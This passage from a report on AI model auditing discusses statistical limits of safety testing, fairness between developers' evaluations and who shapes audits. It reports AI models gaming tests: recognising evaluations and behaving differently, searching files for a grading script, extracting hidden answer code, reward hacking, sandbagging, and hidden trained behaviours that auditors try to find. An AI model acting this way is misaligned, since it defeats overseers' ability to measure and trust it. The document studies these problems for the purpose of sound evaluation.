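Evaluators can also overdo elicitation. If they try 50 prompts and report the best score on the same questions, part of that score is luck. The guide recommends using a handful of questions for exploration, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only for the final result. On a small test, this rule of thumb makes the final result imprecise. If 25 questions remain, a score of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

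Even excellent elicitation doesn't establish the most a model can do. A low score shows that this evaluator, with these tools, couldn't get the model to do the task. Someone with a better prompt or more money might succeed. The model might also have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

The guide mainly covers automated tests of capability. It leaves out tests of safeguards and of a model's tendencies, and refers evaluators to other sources for most questions about agents. It therefore doesn't cover much of what METR and Apollo are investigating inside AI developers.

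### What 300 clean trials prove

If a model fails on a share *p* of requests, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be about 1 per cent. At a million uses a day, that would mean 10,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 trials are too few to show it. An evaluator who wanted to rule out more than one failure a day would need about three million clean trials.

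The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that graders notice every failure. If the 300 requests are 30 rewordings of each of ten ideas, and the model responds the same way to every rewording of an idea, the firm has run only ten independent trials, and the bound is about 26 per cent. If the requests are independent but the graders notice only 60 per cent of failures, the bound is about 1.7 per cent.

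The most damaging assumption is that the test cases are a random sample of real use. Suppose 2 per cent of real requests are in a language that the test left out, and the safeguards fail on all of them. The real failure rate is then at least 2 per cent, but testers would not discover this however many trials they ran in other languages. Attackers make the problem worse because they search for requests that get past the safeguards and share them. An average over ordinary users is a poor guide to how often the safeguards will fail once thousands of people have the same successful request.

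OpenAI has tried to solve the sampling problem by testing models on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehaviour in those replies to forecast the rate after release, then compared the forecast with the actual rate. The work covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

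Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the outcomes used to judge them. The worst miss was on "calculator hacking", a way of gaming training rewards, which they expected in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies but found in 35.2. Where a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84 per cent of the time. Overall, its GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

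Williams and colleagues aimed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in at least about 0.003 per cent of replies. A slightly rarer kind could still occur almost 30 times in a million replies. Their forecasts also exclude business customers, coding products and conversations with attached files. Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's logs, but forecasts based on public collections of chats were still informative, though weaker.

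### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It makes test results a less reliable guide to behaviour in real use, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Running more trials doesn't fix this. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, extra trials only measure its test behaviour more precisely. Awareness can also cause false alarms, since a model might misbehave in a simulation after concluding that nobody can get hurt.

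In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI compared an early and a late checkpoint from one large experimental reinforcement learning run. They measured how often the model's written reasoning showed signs that it thought it was being evaluated. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn (2025) reports that the rate rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. The later checkpoint regularly searched its files for the script that would grade it.

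The same researchers also tested whether this reasoning affected behaviour. Covert misbehaviour increased when they removed thoughts about evaluation from a model's reasoning, and decreased when they inserted such thoughts from another transcript. This is stronger evidence than the rise alone, because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves. But the effects were partial, and two checkpoints from one run can't show how common awareness is in other models. The figures also cover only awareness that the model wrote down. Hobbhahn asks how far anyone can trust the other 80 per cent of results.

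In a newer measurement, *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) avoid that problem by asking models directly. They assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to classify them. They scored each model by how often it rated a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the models scored between 76 and 89 per cent. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

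Li and colleagues treat this as an upper bound on awareness, since a model that can spot a test when asked might not think about it otherwise. The method also assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. Who wrote a conversation can bias the scores. In one experiment, all six models rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use, and the writer's identity explained about 11 per cent of the variation in scores. Questions that worked well on one model could also understate another's awareness. The researchers now choose questions separately for each model and adjust the scores for who wrote the conversation. The adjustment brought results closer to those from a model's own family of conversations, but it can't make public data match a company's private traffic.

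Developers' own reports are mixed on how often models mention being tested and whether this awareness affects their behaviour. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than Anthropic's earlier models had. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested and reasoning about grading had only modest effects on behaviour, but called them trends worth watching. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the Beam model mentioned being evaluated about as often in the developer's tests as on real prompts, except in a test of attempts to bypass its safeguards. The developer cautions that a model's failure to mention an evaluation isn't evidence that it is unaware of being evaluated.

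Researchers can study whether a model recognises a test without saying so by using models built for the purpose. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, during tests but not in real use. If the model adds these labels without mentioning a test, researchers can tell that it has recognised one. Ordinary models don't provide this signal. The same work cites Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem, who found that changing a model's awareness of tests altered its safety behaviour by different amounts, and in different directions, across models. An auditor therefore can't correct a score for awareness by applying a standard adjustment.

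### Making tests harder to recognise

Some signs that a model is being tested matter more than others. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates awareness caused by the task from awareness caused by the test environment. A request to sabotage a competitor may look like a test, but it would also look like one in real use, so the model's suspicion need not make the test differ from real use. Suspicion caused by a fake computer system can, because the fake system appears only in the test.

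*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method intended to make such environments more convincing. It uses Petri, a tool in which one model conducts the audit by inventing a scenario and simulating the computer system around the tested model. The auditing model drafts several versions of its next move, a copy of the tested model criticises them, and the audit continues with the version that the copy picks as most realistic.

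They then asked a copy of the tested model to compare one audit with one real conversation and choose the more realistic one. If the copy couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the audit half the time.

| Tested model | Chose the ordinary audit | Chose the improved audit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

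The method helped every model, but Opus 4.8 still preferred the real conversation 93 per cent of the time. In separate coding tests, Ahlqvist and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's figure to 9 per cent by combining the method with the software that developers supply for coding agents, such as Claude Code. The task itself wasn't the whole problem, because even when the researchers recreated 50 real coding tasks, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 chose the recreation less than 20 per cent of the time under either technique alone. Combining the techniques didn't help.

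Making audits more realistic has drawbacks. The improved audits drifted from the subject they were supposed to test, especially with GPT-5.5. A copy of the audited model also helps design the test, so the two could collude, though the researchers saw no sign of this. When they used a similar amount of computing power for longer audits instead, they found more concerning behaviour, but in less realistic settings. An evaluator with a limited budget may therefore have to choose between finding as many faults as possible and learning how the model would behave in ordinary use.

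More accurate details don't always make a test more believable to the model. Hobbhahn describes a test that mentioned the successor to OpenAI's o4-mini. The model treated o4 and o5 as nonexistent, so his team had to rewrite the scenario to fit the model's mistake. He worries that every remedy may make models' awareness of being tested less visible without making it less common.

### How well do automated auditors work?

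Evaluators increasingly let AI agents run whole investigations. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often one such agent found a hidden behaviour. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to admit it. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right.

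With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of investigations. With its best tool, which had another model write varied openings for the tested model to continue, it succeeded in 58 per cent. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the tested model. Averaged across tools, the agent found 51.3 per cent of hidden behaviours in the easiest group but only 22.2 per cent in the hardest. By the earlier formula for clean audits, a clean result at the lower rate would reduce a 20 per cent chance of a flaw only to about 16 per cent.

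Tools that inspected the models' internals did worse than the best tools that used only inputs and outputs. This weakens the assumption that deeper access will produce a better audit, although the result may be due more to the agent using the tools than to the access. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often ignored useful tools or failed to draw the right conclusion from what they found. In one case, a tool pointed to features of competitive programming problems, but the agent still missed that the model was cheating on programming tests.

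The results don't include a false-alarm rate for sound models, because every tested model had a planted behaviour. The ten-guess rule also lets an agent be wrong nine times without penalty. One tool meant to make models more honest led them to confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed the false leads. False alarms matter most when real faults are rare. Suppose 5 of 100 models have a hidden fault, and an agent detects 58 per cent of the faults but raises an alarm on 10 per cent of sound models. It would raise about 12 alarms, of which only about 3 would be right.

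These figures may not apply to current frontier models. The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, a much weaker model, and a stronger investigator might do better. But deliberately planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. Before relying on an automated auditor, an evaluator should test it on both sound and flawed models and publish the error rate for each.

### What an auditor can promise

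A fair regime can require auditors to state how uncertain their findings are. They should describe the cases that the margin of error covers, because "below 1 per cent" means little to a reader who doesn't know which requests were sampled. Auditors can also disclose how they elicited the model's behaviour, including the tools, the number of attempts, the settings they tried and rejected, and whether the safety filters were on. If the model's outputs mentioned being tested, auditors can report how often.

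Evaluators can also match their claims to the evidence. After a clean test, the power-grid firm could defend the claim "We found no dangerous help in 300 requests of this kind, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1 per cent", but not "The safeguards are safe". Evaluators can check their calibration over time by publishing forecasts and comparing them with what happens after release, as OpenAI did. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) passes on a recommendation from France's evaluation institute to decide in advance what results would change the next step, which would make it harder to explain away an unwelcome score.

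An audit regime can't reasonably require proof that a model lacks a dangerous ability or hidden tendency. The ability might appear with a method the auditor didn't try. The tendency might appear only in situations the auditor didn't create, or the model might hide it after recognising a test. A rule that demanded such proof would either block every release or encourage auditors to sign statements they couldn't support.

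This standard doesn't require certainty, which audits in any industry would fail to provide. Financial auditors work from samples and offer "reasonable assurance", which is high but not absolute. If none of 3,000 patients in a drug trial has a particular side effect, it could still affect about 1 patient in 1,000, which is one reason regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval. Under the same standard, AI auditors should state the limits of their evaluations, and developers should keep looking for failures after release.

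Other products can also detect when they are being tested. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. American regulators announced in 2015 that some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road. Testing cars on the road helps catch this kind of cheating, and sampling real conversations may help in a similar way with AI. But engineers had written Volkswagen's software, so investigators could look for the code and the people responsible. A model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, and auditors don't yet have a reliable way to find out whether it has.

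## Can competing developers be tested alike?

A small error in one model's score may harm nobody until a customer or regulator compares that score with a rival's. The error can then determine which developer ranks higher. Leventhal's consistency rule is meant to keep such comparisons fair, but identical test conditions can favor one model over another.

### Three meanings of consistency

A test can be consistent in three ways. *Equal treatment* means every developer faces the same rules. *Repeatability* means one evaluator gets the same result when it runs a test again. *Reproducibility* means different evaluators get the same result. A regime can have any of these without the others. For example, if the same careless grader spends one afternoon on each model, the developers receive equal treatment but unreliable scores.

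ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, relates repeatability to reproducibility with a short formula:

s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

Here s_r is the standard deviation of one evaluator's results when it repeats a test, s_L is the standard deviation of different evaluators' long-run averages (L stands for "laboratory"), and s_R is the standard deviation of single results from different evaluators. The formula adds the squares because the two sources of error are independent.

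Suppose s_r is 3 points and s_L is 4. Then s_R is the square root of 9 + 16, which is 5. The difference between two evaluators' results has a standard deviation √2 times as large, about 7 points, so their scores for the same model can differ by chance by about 14 points at the 95 per cent level. A developer that scores 70 with one evaluator therefore hasn't shown that its model is better than a rival that scored 60 with another.

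Repeating the test reduces each evaluator's own noise but not the difference between evaluators. If each evaluator averaged nine runs, the noise would fall from 3 points to 1, but their scores could still be about 11 points apart. Having one evaluator test both models would be cheaper. If that evaluator's habits raised or lowered both scores equally, the effect would cancel out in the comparison, and single runs of two equally good models would differ by no more than about 8 points in 95 per cent of cases.

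When the same evaluator tests two models, the evaluator's habits cancel out only if they affect both models equally. A harness, the software around a model during a test, may work well with one model and poorly with another. Neither repeating the test nor sharing an evaluator removes that error.

### One model, two harnesses

The clearest recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals players must work out for themselves. The score compares how many actions a model takes with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's model scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

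The Standard harness is minimal and the same for every company. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it carries hidden reasoning over from one request to the next and condenses long histories (compaction) instead of cutting them off. ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

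| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Each of the two headline figures is the best of six scores under its harness, and the two come from different effort levels. At the same level, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. Under its ARC Prize testing policy, the foundation uses a single run and doesn't average scores, so nobody can tell from the table whether the odd dip at low effort would happen again.

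OpenAI had already argued against the fixed harness in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI trains its models with these features and uses them in its products, so it has a fair complaint about a test that switches them off.

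ARC Prize also has a good reason for its fixed harness. It wants to measure the model's general ability, and much of a score can come from a clever enough harness. The Decoder describes testing with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a known game with a hand-crafted harness, and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. This is a stronger argument against harnesses with built-in strategies than against the Provider Adapter, which manages the model's memory but contains no strategy for the game.

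Confusion began when people compared results across harnesses. OpenAI used the 99.9 per cent figure in its launch announcement, and news outlets, including TNW by its own admission, compared it with Sol's 7.8 per cent from the Standard harness. The like-for-like figures are 62.7 and 7.8 per cent, which is still a roughly eightfold improvement.

The effect on competitors' scores could be just as large. Claude Opus 5 has an official score of 30.16 per cent, but Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims to have reached 99.95 per cent with the same model and its own harness. Because this is a vendor's claim about its own product, it needs independent checking. If it is correct, the gap between Astra's 99.9 per cent and Opus 5's official score is weak evidence of which model is better.

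Equal treatment also depends on whether an evaluator follows its own rules. ARC Prize's policy caps the cost of a single run on the semi-private games at $10,000. All 12 of Astra's runs cost more, from $17,332 to $49,791, and the foundation's report on Astra doesn't explain the exception. Stopping the runs early might have produced meaningless scores, but a rival would want to know whether it could have the same exception. The policy also requires commercial providers to earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that companies of that size are under commercial pressure not to tune their models to a benchmark. A smaller company selling access to a closed model therefore can't get a verified score.

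### How should an evaluator score cheating?

Even when the harness stays the same, results can depend on how the evaluator scores cheating. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness.

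METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

- Counting cheating attempts as failures, which is its standard rule, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Discarding the attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several informative long tasks then had no data.
- Counting the attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours.

The interval around 11.3 hours excludes both other estimates because it accounts for sampling error but not for the choice of scoring rule. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

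Equal treatment favours the 11.3-hour figure, since it comes from the rule that METR normally applies. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, this puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. But the same rule may measure different things in different models. An honest failure is some evidence that a model can't do a task, whereas a model that cheats might still have been able to do it properly. The more a model cheats, the more its score reflects its conduct instead of its ability.

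The rule also penalises only the cheating that METR detects, so a model that hid its cheating better would get a higher score. METR believes its prompts and the wording of its tasks can influence how often a model cheats. Some of the difference between two developers' models could therefore come from one model taking the instructions more literally.

METR settled the safety question by looking at the long-term trend in AI capabilities and at other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That was probably the best judgment available, but it relied partly on OpenAI's own numbers, which a rival could reasonably question. METR could instead close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks, but to keep the comparison fair, it would also have to retest earlier models on the repaired tasks, if those models were still available.

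### The best of 27 attempts

Even under a uniform scoring rule, a developer can gain an advantage by taking the test many times and publishing only its best score. In 2025 this issue led to a public dispute about Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied data from 2 million of these contests and found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, while Google had tested ten between January and March. A company could see how its variants scored and keep the weaker results private.

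Testing several variants and publishing only the best score raises a developer's result even if all the variants are equally good. Each score is the variant's true level plus random noise that averages zero. If the noise is normally distributed, the highest of 27 scores will be, on average, about two standard deviations above the true level. A developer that submits only one model doesn't get this advantage.

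How much a developer gains from this luck depends on how noisy the scores are. As a test, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. With that much noise, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would average a little over 20 points above its true level.

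Arena, the leaderboard's operator, replied that the margins of error for the two copies overlap, so the gap between them is ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but a developer exploits this noise when it picks the best of many scores. Arena's better argument is that the advantage fades as people cast new votes on the chosen model. By its analysis, the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and falls to zero as more votes arrive. If the final score gives equal weight to old and new votes, for example, about half the original advantage remains.

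Arena also had reason to object to the paper's largest estimate, a simulated gain from private testing. Arena says the result depends on a variance that Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. The paper puts the gain at about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The statistical effect is real, but neither number reliably measures its size on the leaderboard.

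Fresh votes don't remove the advantage of choosing a variant that voters actually prefer. Arena thinks this is good, because a benchmark should help companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues fear that companies learn to please Arena's voters without making their models better in general. They found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent increased its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Arena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items graded by a language model, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain on the leaderboard itself. The experiment still supports the concern about unequal access to Arena data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third.

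The two sides also disagree about what equal treatment means. Arena says any company may test as many variants as it likes, within the system's capacity, and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Cohere employs several of the paper's authors and competes with the companies they criticise. Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic laboratories, though, and suspect that only some developers knew the option existed. Permission to test 27 variants is also of little use to a laboratory that can afford to build only one.

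Arena has since changed some of its rules. The April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* states that all providers may test multiple variants. If a model was tested anonymously before release, its score remains preliminary until the model has collected enough fresh votes. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, but a company can still withdraw an unreleased variant without publishing its score. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time. The new rules include neither measure.

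Developers could select audits in the same way. Suppose a developer privately commissioned five equally good evaluators and published only the most favourable report. With the s_R of 5 points from the earlier example, its published score would be about 6 points too favourable on average. A public register that listed every audit before it began would let readers see how many reports were missing.

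### When rivals test each other

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried another way to get comparable results by testing each other's public models for signs of misalignment. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half, which covered tendencies such as flattering users and helping with misuse. OpenAI (2025) published its half the same day. Each company used its own internal tests, so the exercise drew on expertise that few outside evaluators have.

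But each company knew its own models far better than its rival's. Its staff would know which settings worked best for their own models, and might mistake a poor setup for a weakness in an unfamiliar one. There could also be a bias in the other direction, and the two can't be assumed to cancel out. If a company has spent months fixing the faults that its tests reveal, its own model should do well on those tests, while its rival has had no chance to prepare for them.

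VentureBeat reports that Anthropic left OpenAI's o3-pro out of its evaluation because the model was not compatible with the programming interface that Anthropic's tools supported best. An evaluator that tests only the models its software can handle may miss results that would have reflected badly or well on a developer.

Both companies also relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models, which can change the ranking. Suppose one developer's model refuses 99 of 100 dangerous requests and has no external filter. Its rival's model refuses only 90, but a filter catches 95 per cent of the rest. The first developer's finished product lets one request through, and the second's lets through an average of 0.5. With the filter off, the second lets through ten. Switching off safeguards is a sensible way to study the models themselves, but it is unfair to the second developer if readers take the results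 as a measure of its finished product.

According to VentureBeat, the exercise was meant to find out how often the models departed from the behaviour their developers wanted, not to compare the models directly. Its account still includes a direct comparison, reporting that Claude models had higher success rates at subtle sabotage. Readers are likely to look for a winner once two companies publish findings about each other.

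### Shared methods and secret questions

Government bodies have begun to set common rules for evaluations. Under the 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria and graders for every model, but evaluators have more freedom over prompts and settings. An evaluator who wants to find the most a model can do should adapt them to that model.

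Adapting the test gives evaluators many chances to favour one model, even by accident. The guide says they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, so that others can judge whether the test was fair. It also recommends preregistration, in which evaluators agree and review their experiments before starting work on the model. This makes it harder to keep adjusting the settings for one developer until the score looks right.

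Because a provider may run a model in a degraded form, the guide tells evaluators to compare early results with the developer's reported scores and investigate large differences. This advice could itself introduce bias if an evaluator searches for bugs whenever a score is lower than the developer's but accepts higher scores without question. The evaluator would then correct more of the errors that hurt the developer than of those that help it. Evaluators should check surprising results in both directions, and do so for every developer.

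The guide does not cover Sol's time horizon or the power-grid audit, but UK AISI says the network will give particular attention to agents in its next round of best practices.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a stricter approach to equal treatment. In July 2026 it launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme, which tests models on data their developers have never seen. According to NIST (2026), it uses the same data, metrics and scoring for every model and tests submissions in the order they arrive. The *AITE Overview* adds that NIST posts the results of all submitted systems with the names of the organisations that entered them, so a developer could still enter many variants but couldn't hide the ones that did badly.

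ARC Prize can't keep its questions as secret, because it sends its semi-private games to developers' servers. It requires developers not to retain the games, but acknowledges that some may leak over time.

The NIST programme is too small to show how this would work for frontier models. It began with three tests: controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), checking human genetic variants, and recognising public safety events in images. It had results from only one model. Participation is voluntary, and NIST warns in its *FAQs* against expecting similar performance on new tasks. NIST accepts any model that works with its programming interface, but if that interface suits some models better than others, using secret test data won't remove the advantage.

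### Fixed or tailored tests?

A fixed protocol gives every model the same prompts, tools and budget. Outsiders can easily check whether an evaluator followed it, and no developer can negotiate better terms. But it can greatly underestimate a model that needs a different setup. Suppose two models could each complete 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks under the best conditions. Under a fixed protocol, one might score 55 per cent and the other only 30. A regulator that restricts any model scoring above 50 per cent would restrict the first and clear the second, although they are equally dangerous. The first developer could legitimately complain, and the public would be falsely reassured about the second model.

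Tailored elicitation could get both scores close to 60, but the result depends on the evaluator's skill and persistence. If the evaluator spends three weeks on one model and three days on the other, nobody can tell whether a difference in scores comes from the models or from the effort. The same problem arises when one developer lets evaluators try settings that another withholds.

A fixed test is usually better for ranking models or tracking progress, because those uses depend on comparing results. When evaluators need to decide whether a model has a dangerous ability, a tailored test is better, because someone who wants to misuse the model won't limit themselves to a standard harness.

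Evaluators who tailor a test to each model can still treat developers equally by fixing the rules for tailoring. They can give each model the same amount of staff time and computing power, ask each developer to suggest settings by the same deadline, and stop under the same conditions. For example, an evaluator might stop once ten successive changes have raised the score by less than one point in total. These rules would prevent obvious favouritism, but they couldn't guarantee that both models came equally close to their best possible scores. An evaluator that has worked with one company's models for years will probably get higher scores from them in the same amount of time.

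Developers' incentives also differ between the two kinds of test. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI wanted a high score, so it had reason to point out the settings that produced one. On a test of whether a model can help make a weapon, the developer benefits from a low score and may keep quiet about settings that would raise it. Evaluators therefore shouldn't rely on developers to volunteer this information. Evaluators should be entitled to know how the developer configures the model in its own products and internal tests.

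### Would reporting both scores solve the problem?

ARC Prize has decided to report results from both of its harnesses, with clear labels, which is better than choosing one. The fixed-harness score lets readers compare Astra with other models, while the adapter score shows what Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI designed. The gap between the scores also shows how much the result depends on the software around the model.

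Testing a model with two harnesses costs more than testing it with one. ARC Prize's 12 runs of Astra cost about $358,500 at retail prices, but comparing the harnesses at a single effort level would have cost much less. An evaluator with a limited budget may have to choose between testing one model twice and testing two models once each.

People also leave out the labels when they repeat scores, as the news coverage of Astra showed. A developer will advertise its higher score, and a journalist may compare it with a rival's lower one. An evaluator can make such comparisons less likely by publishing separate rankings for fixed and tailored tests, and by requiring companies that use its name or badge to state which kind of test produced a score.

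METR was right to report all three time horizons for Sol, because a single number would have hidden how much the result depended on the treatment of cheating. But a regulator with a limit of 50 hours would have cleared the model under the first method and restricted it under the other two. A regulator that sets such a limit should specify the scoring rule and the type of harness before testing begins, so that the developer and its critics can't each choose the figure that suits them.

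## Whose views and interests count in an audit?

Testing every developer the same way doesn't help people whose language or problem is missing from every test. Under Leventhal's representativeness rule, a procedure should reflect the concerns of all the groups it may affect. In an audit, this applies separately to who helps choose the questions and decide what counts as harm (*representation*) and to which languages, users and uses the tests include (*representativeness*).

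An audit can include people's views without covering their interests, or the reverse. Suppose the power-grid firm asks residents of a city that has suffered blackouts to help decide what counts as dangerous assistance, then sends all 300 requests in English. The residents have a say, but the tests leave out everyone who writes in another language. The reverse happened in 2024, when government AI institutes ran a joint pilot test that reported results for Swahili and Yoruba. Adan and colleagues found no documented African role in that analysis.

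An audit that uses a representative sample can still miss problems that affect a small group. If safeguards fail on 1 per cent of English requests and 10 per cent of Kiswahili ones, and 1 request in 100 is in Kiswahili, the overall failure rate is 1.09 per cent, which is almost the same as the English rate. A typical random sample of 300 would contain three Kiswahili requests, and there is a 73 per cent chance that the safeguards would handle all three correctly. The auditor has to test each language separately, with enough requests in each to find the problem.

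### Scope decides the finding

An audit's scope can determine its result before testing starts. An auditor who tests only whether a model helps people build weapons will not learn whether it helps scammers write to pensioners, and an audit limited to fraud and discrimination will not detect weapons risks. After either audit, the developer can say that an independent auditor examined its model.

The embedded programmes focus mostly on catastrophic risks. All four assignments at OpenAI concern misalignment or the training of its models, and SecureBio is reviewing chemical and biological risks at Anthropic. METR's assignment at Anthropic is broad enough to include everyday harms, but METR's past work has mostly concerned what models can do on their own. None of the published assignments is mainly about fraud, discrimination or children.

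Other people have raised those risks. Kenya's institute wrote tests on fraud, phishing and impersonation for an international exercise. An artist investigated whether the image generator Midjourney was copying other people's work. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* describes Team Human, a campaign that more than 60 online creators launched in October 2026. The campaign warns about deepfakes, mass surveillance and effects on children. It also calls for an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI, so concern about everyday harms and catastrophes does not divide neatly between the public and experts.

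There is a good case for specialised audits. A team of six with four months can test only a few claims properly, and someone who knows how to assess a virology answer may know nothing about consumer fraud. Victims of everyday harms can also complain, which gives a developer some chance to correct those harms after release, while a catastrophe may leave no such chance.

But complaints only work when people know what happened to them. Someone who loses money to a convincing scam letter may never learn that a model wrote it. Even a harm that affects only 1 user in 10,000 will reach 10,000 people if a product has 100 million users. And if every audit is specialised, somebody still has to decide which specialisms to pay for. At present, developers mostly make that decision, with some influence from evaluators and their funders.

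Individual audits can stay specialised if the range of risks considered is broad. Before appointing evaluators, a developer or regulator could publish a list of risks, invite comments on it, and state which evaluator will cover each risk and which risks nobody will cover. Evaluators could repeat the uncovered risks beside their findings in each report. This wouldn't fund the missing tests, but it would make it harder to present an audit of one risk as covering the whole model.

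### Auditors who believed in involvement but rarely documented it

The best-known evidence on involving affected people predates ChatGPT. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues (2022) surveyed 152 people in or around algorithm auditing, 56 of whom had worked on an audit. Of the 46 auditors who answered a question about involving those most at risk of harm, 19 (41 per cent) called it critical. Only two linked to documentation of an audit method that showed such involvement.

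The gap may be smaller than those figures suggest, because auditors shared little about their work in general. When the researchers asked 43 of them for a link to their audit process, only seven supplied any documentation, and several said that client confidentiality prevented it. Where involvement did happen, it may have had little effect. An internal auditor at a social media company recalled many workshops and sticky notes but had never seen them change a model, its code or its data.

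The survey is now useful mainly as history. Most respondents were American or European, with one auditor each from Africa, Asia and South America. The respondents assessed systems such as hiring and credit tools. The people at risk from a hiring tool are fairly easy to identify, because they are the applicants. A frontier model can affect almost anyone, so an auditor who wants to involve the people at risk must first decide which of them to include.

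Two years later, *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), suggested a more modest test. It said an audit should check whether the company has adequate controls to ensure that it seeks and uses the views of workers, consumers and communities. An auditor can check this from records of what people said and what the company changed as a result. But a company could consult people diligently about its product and still give them no say in the audit.

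### Ten languages and two models

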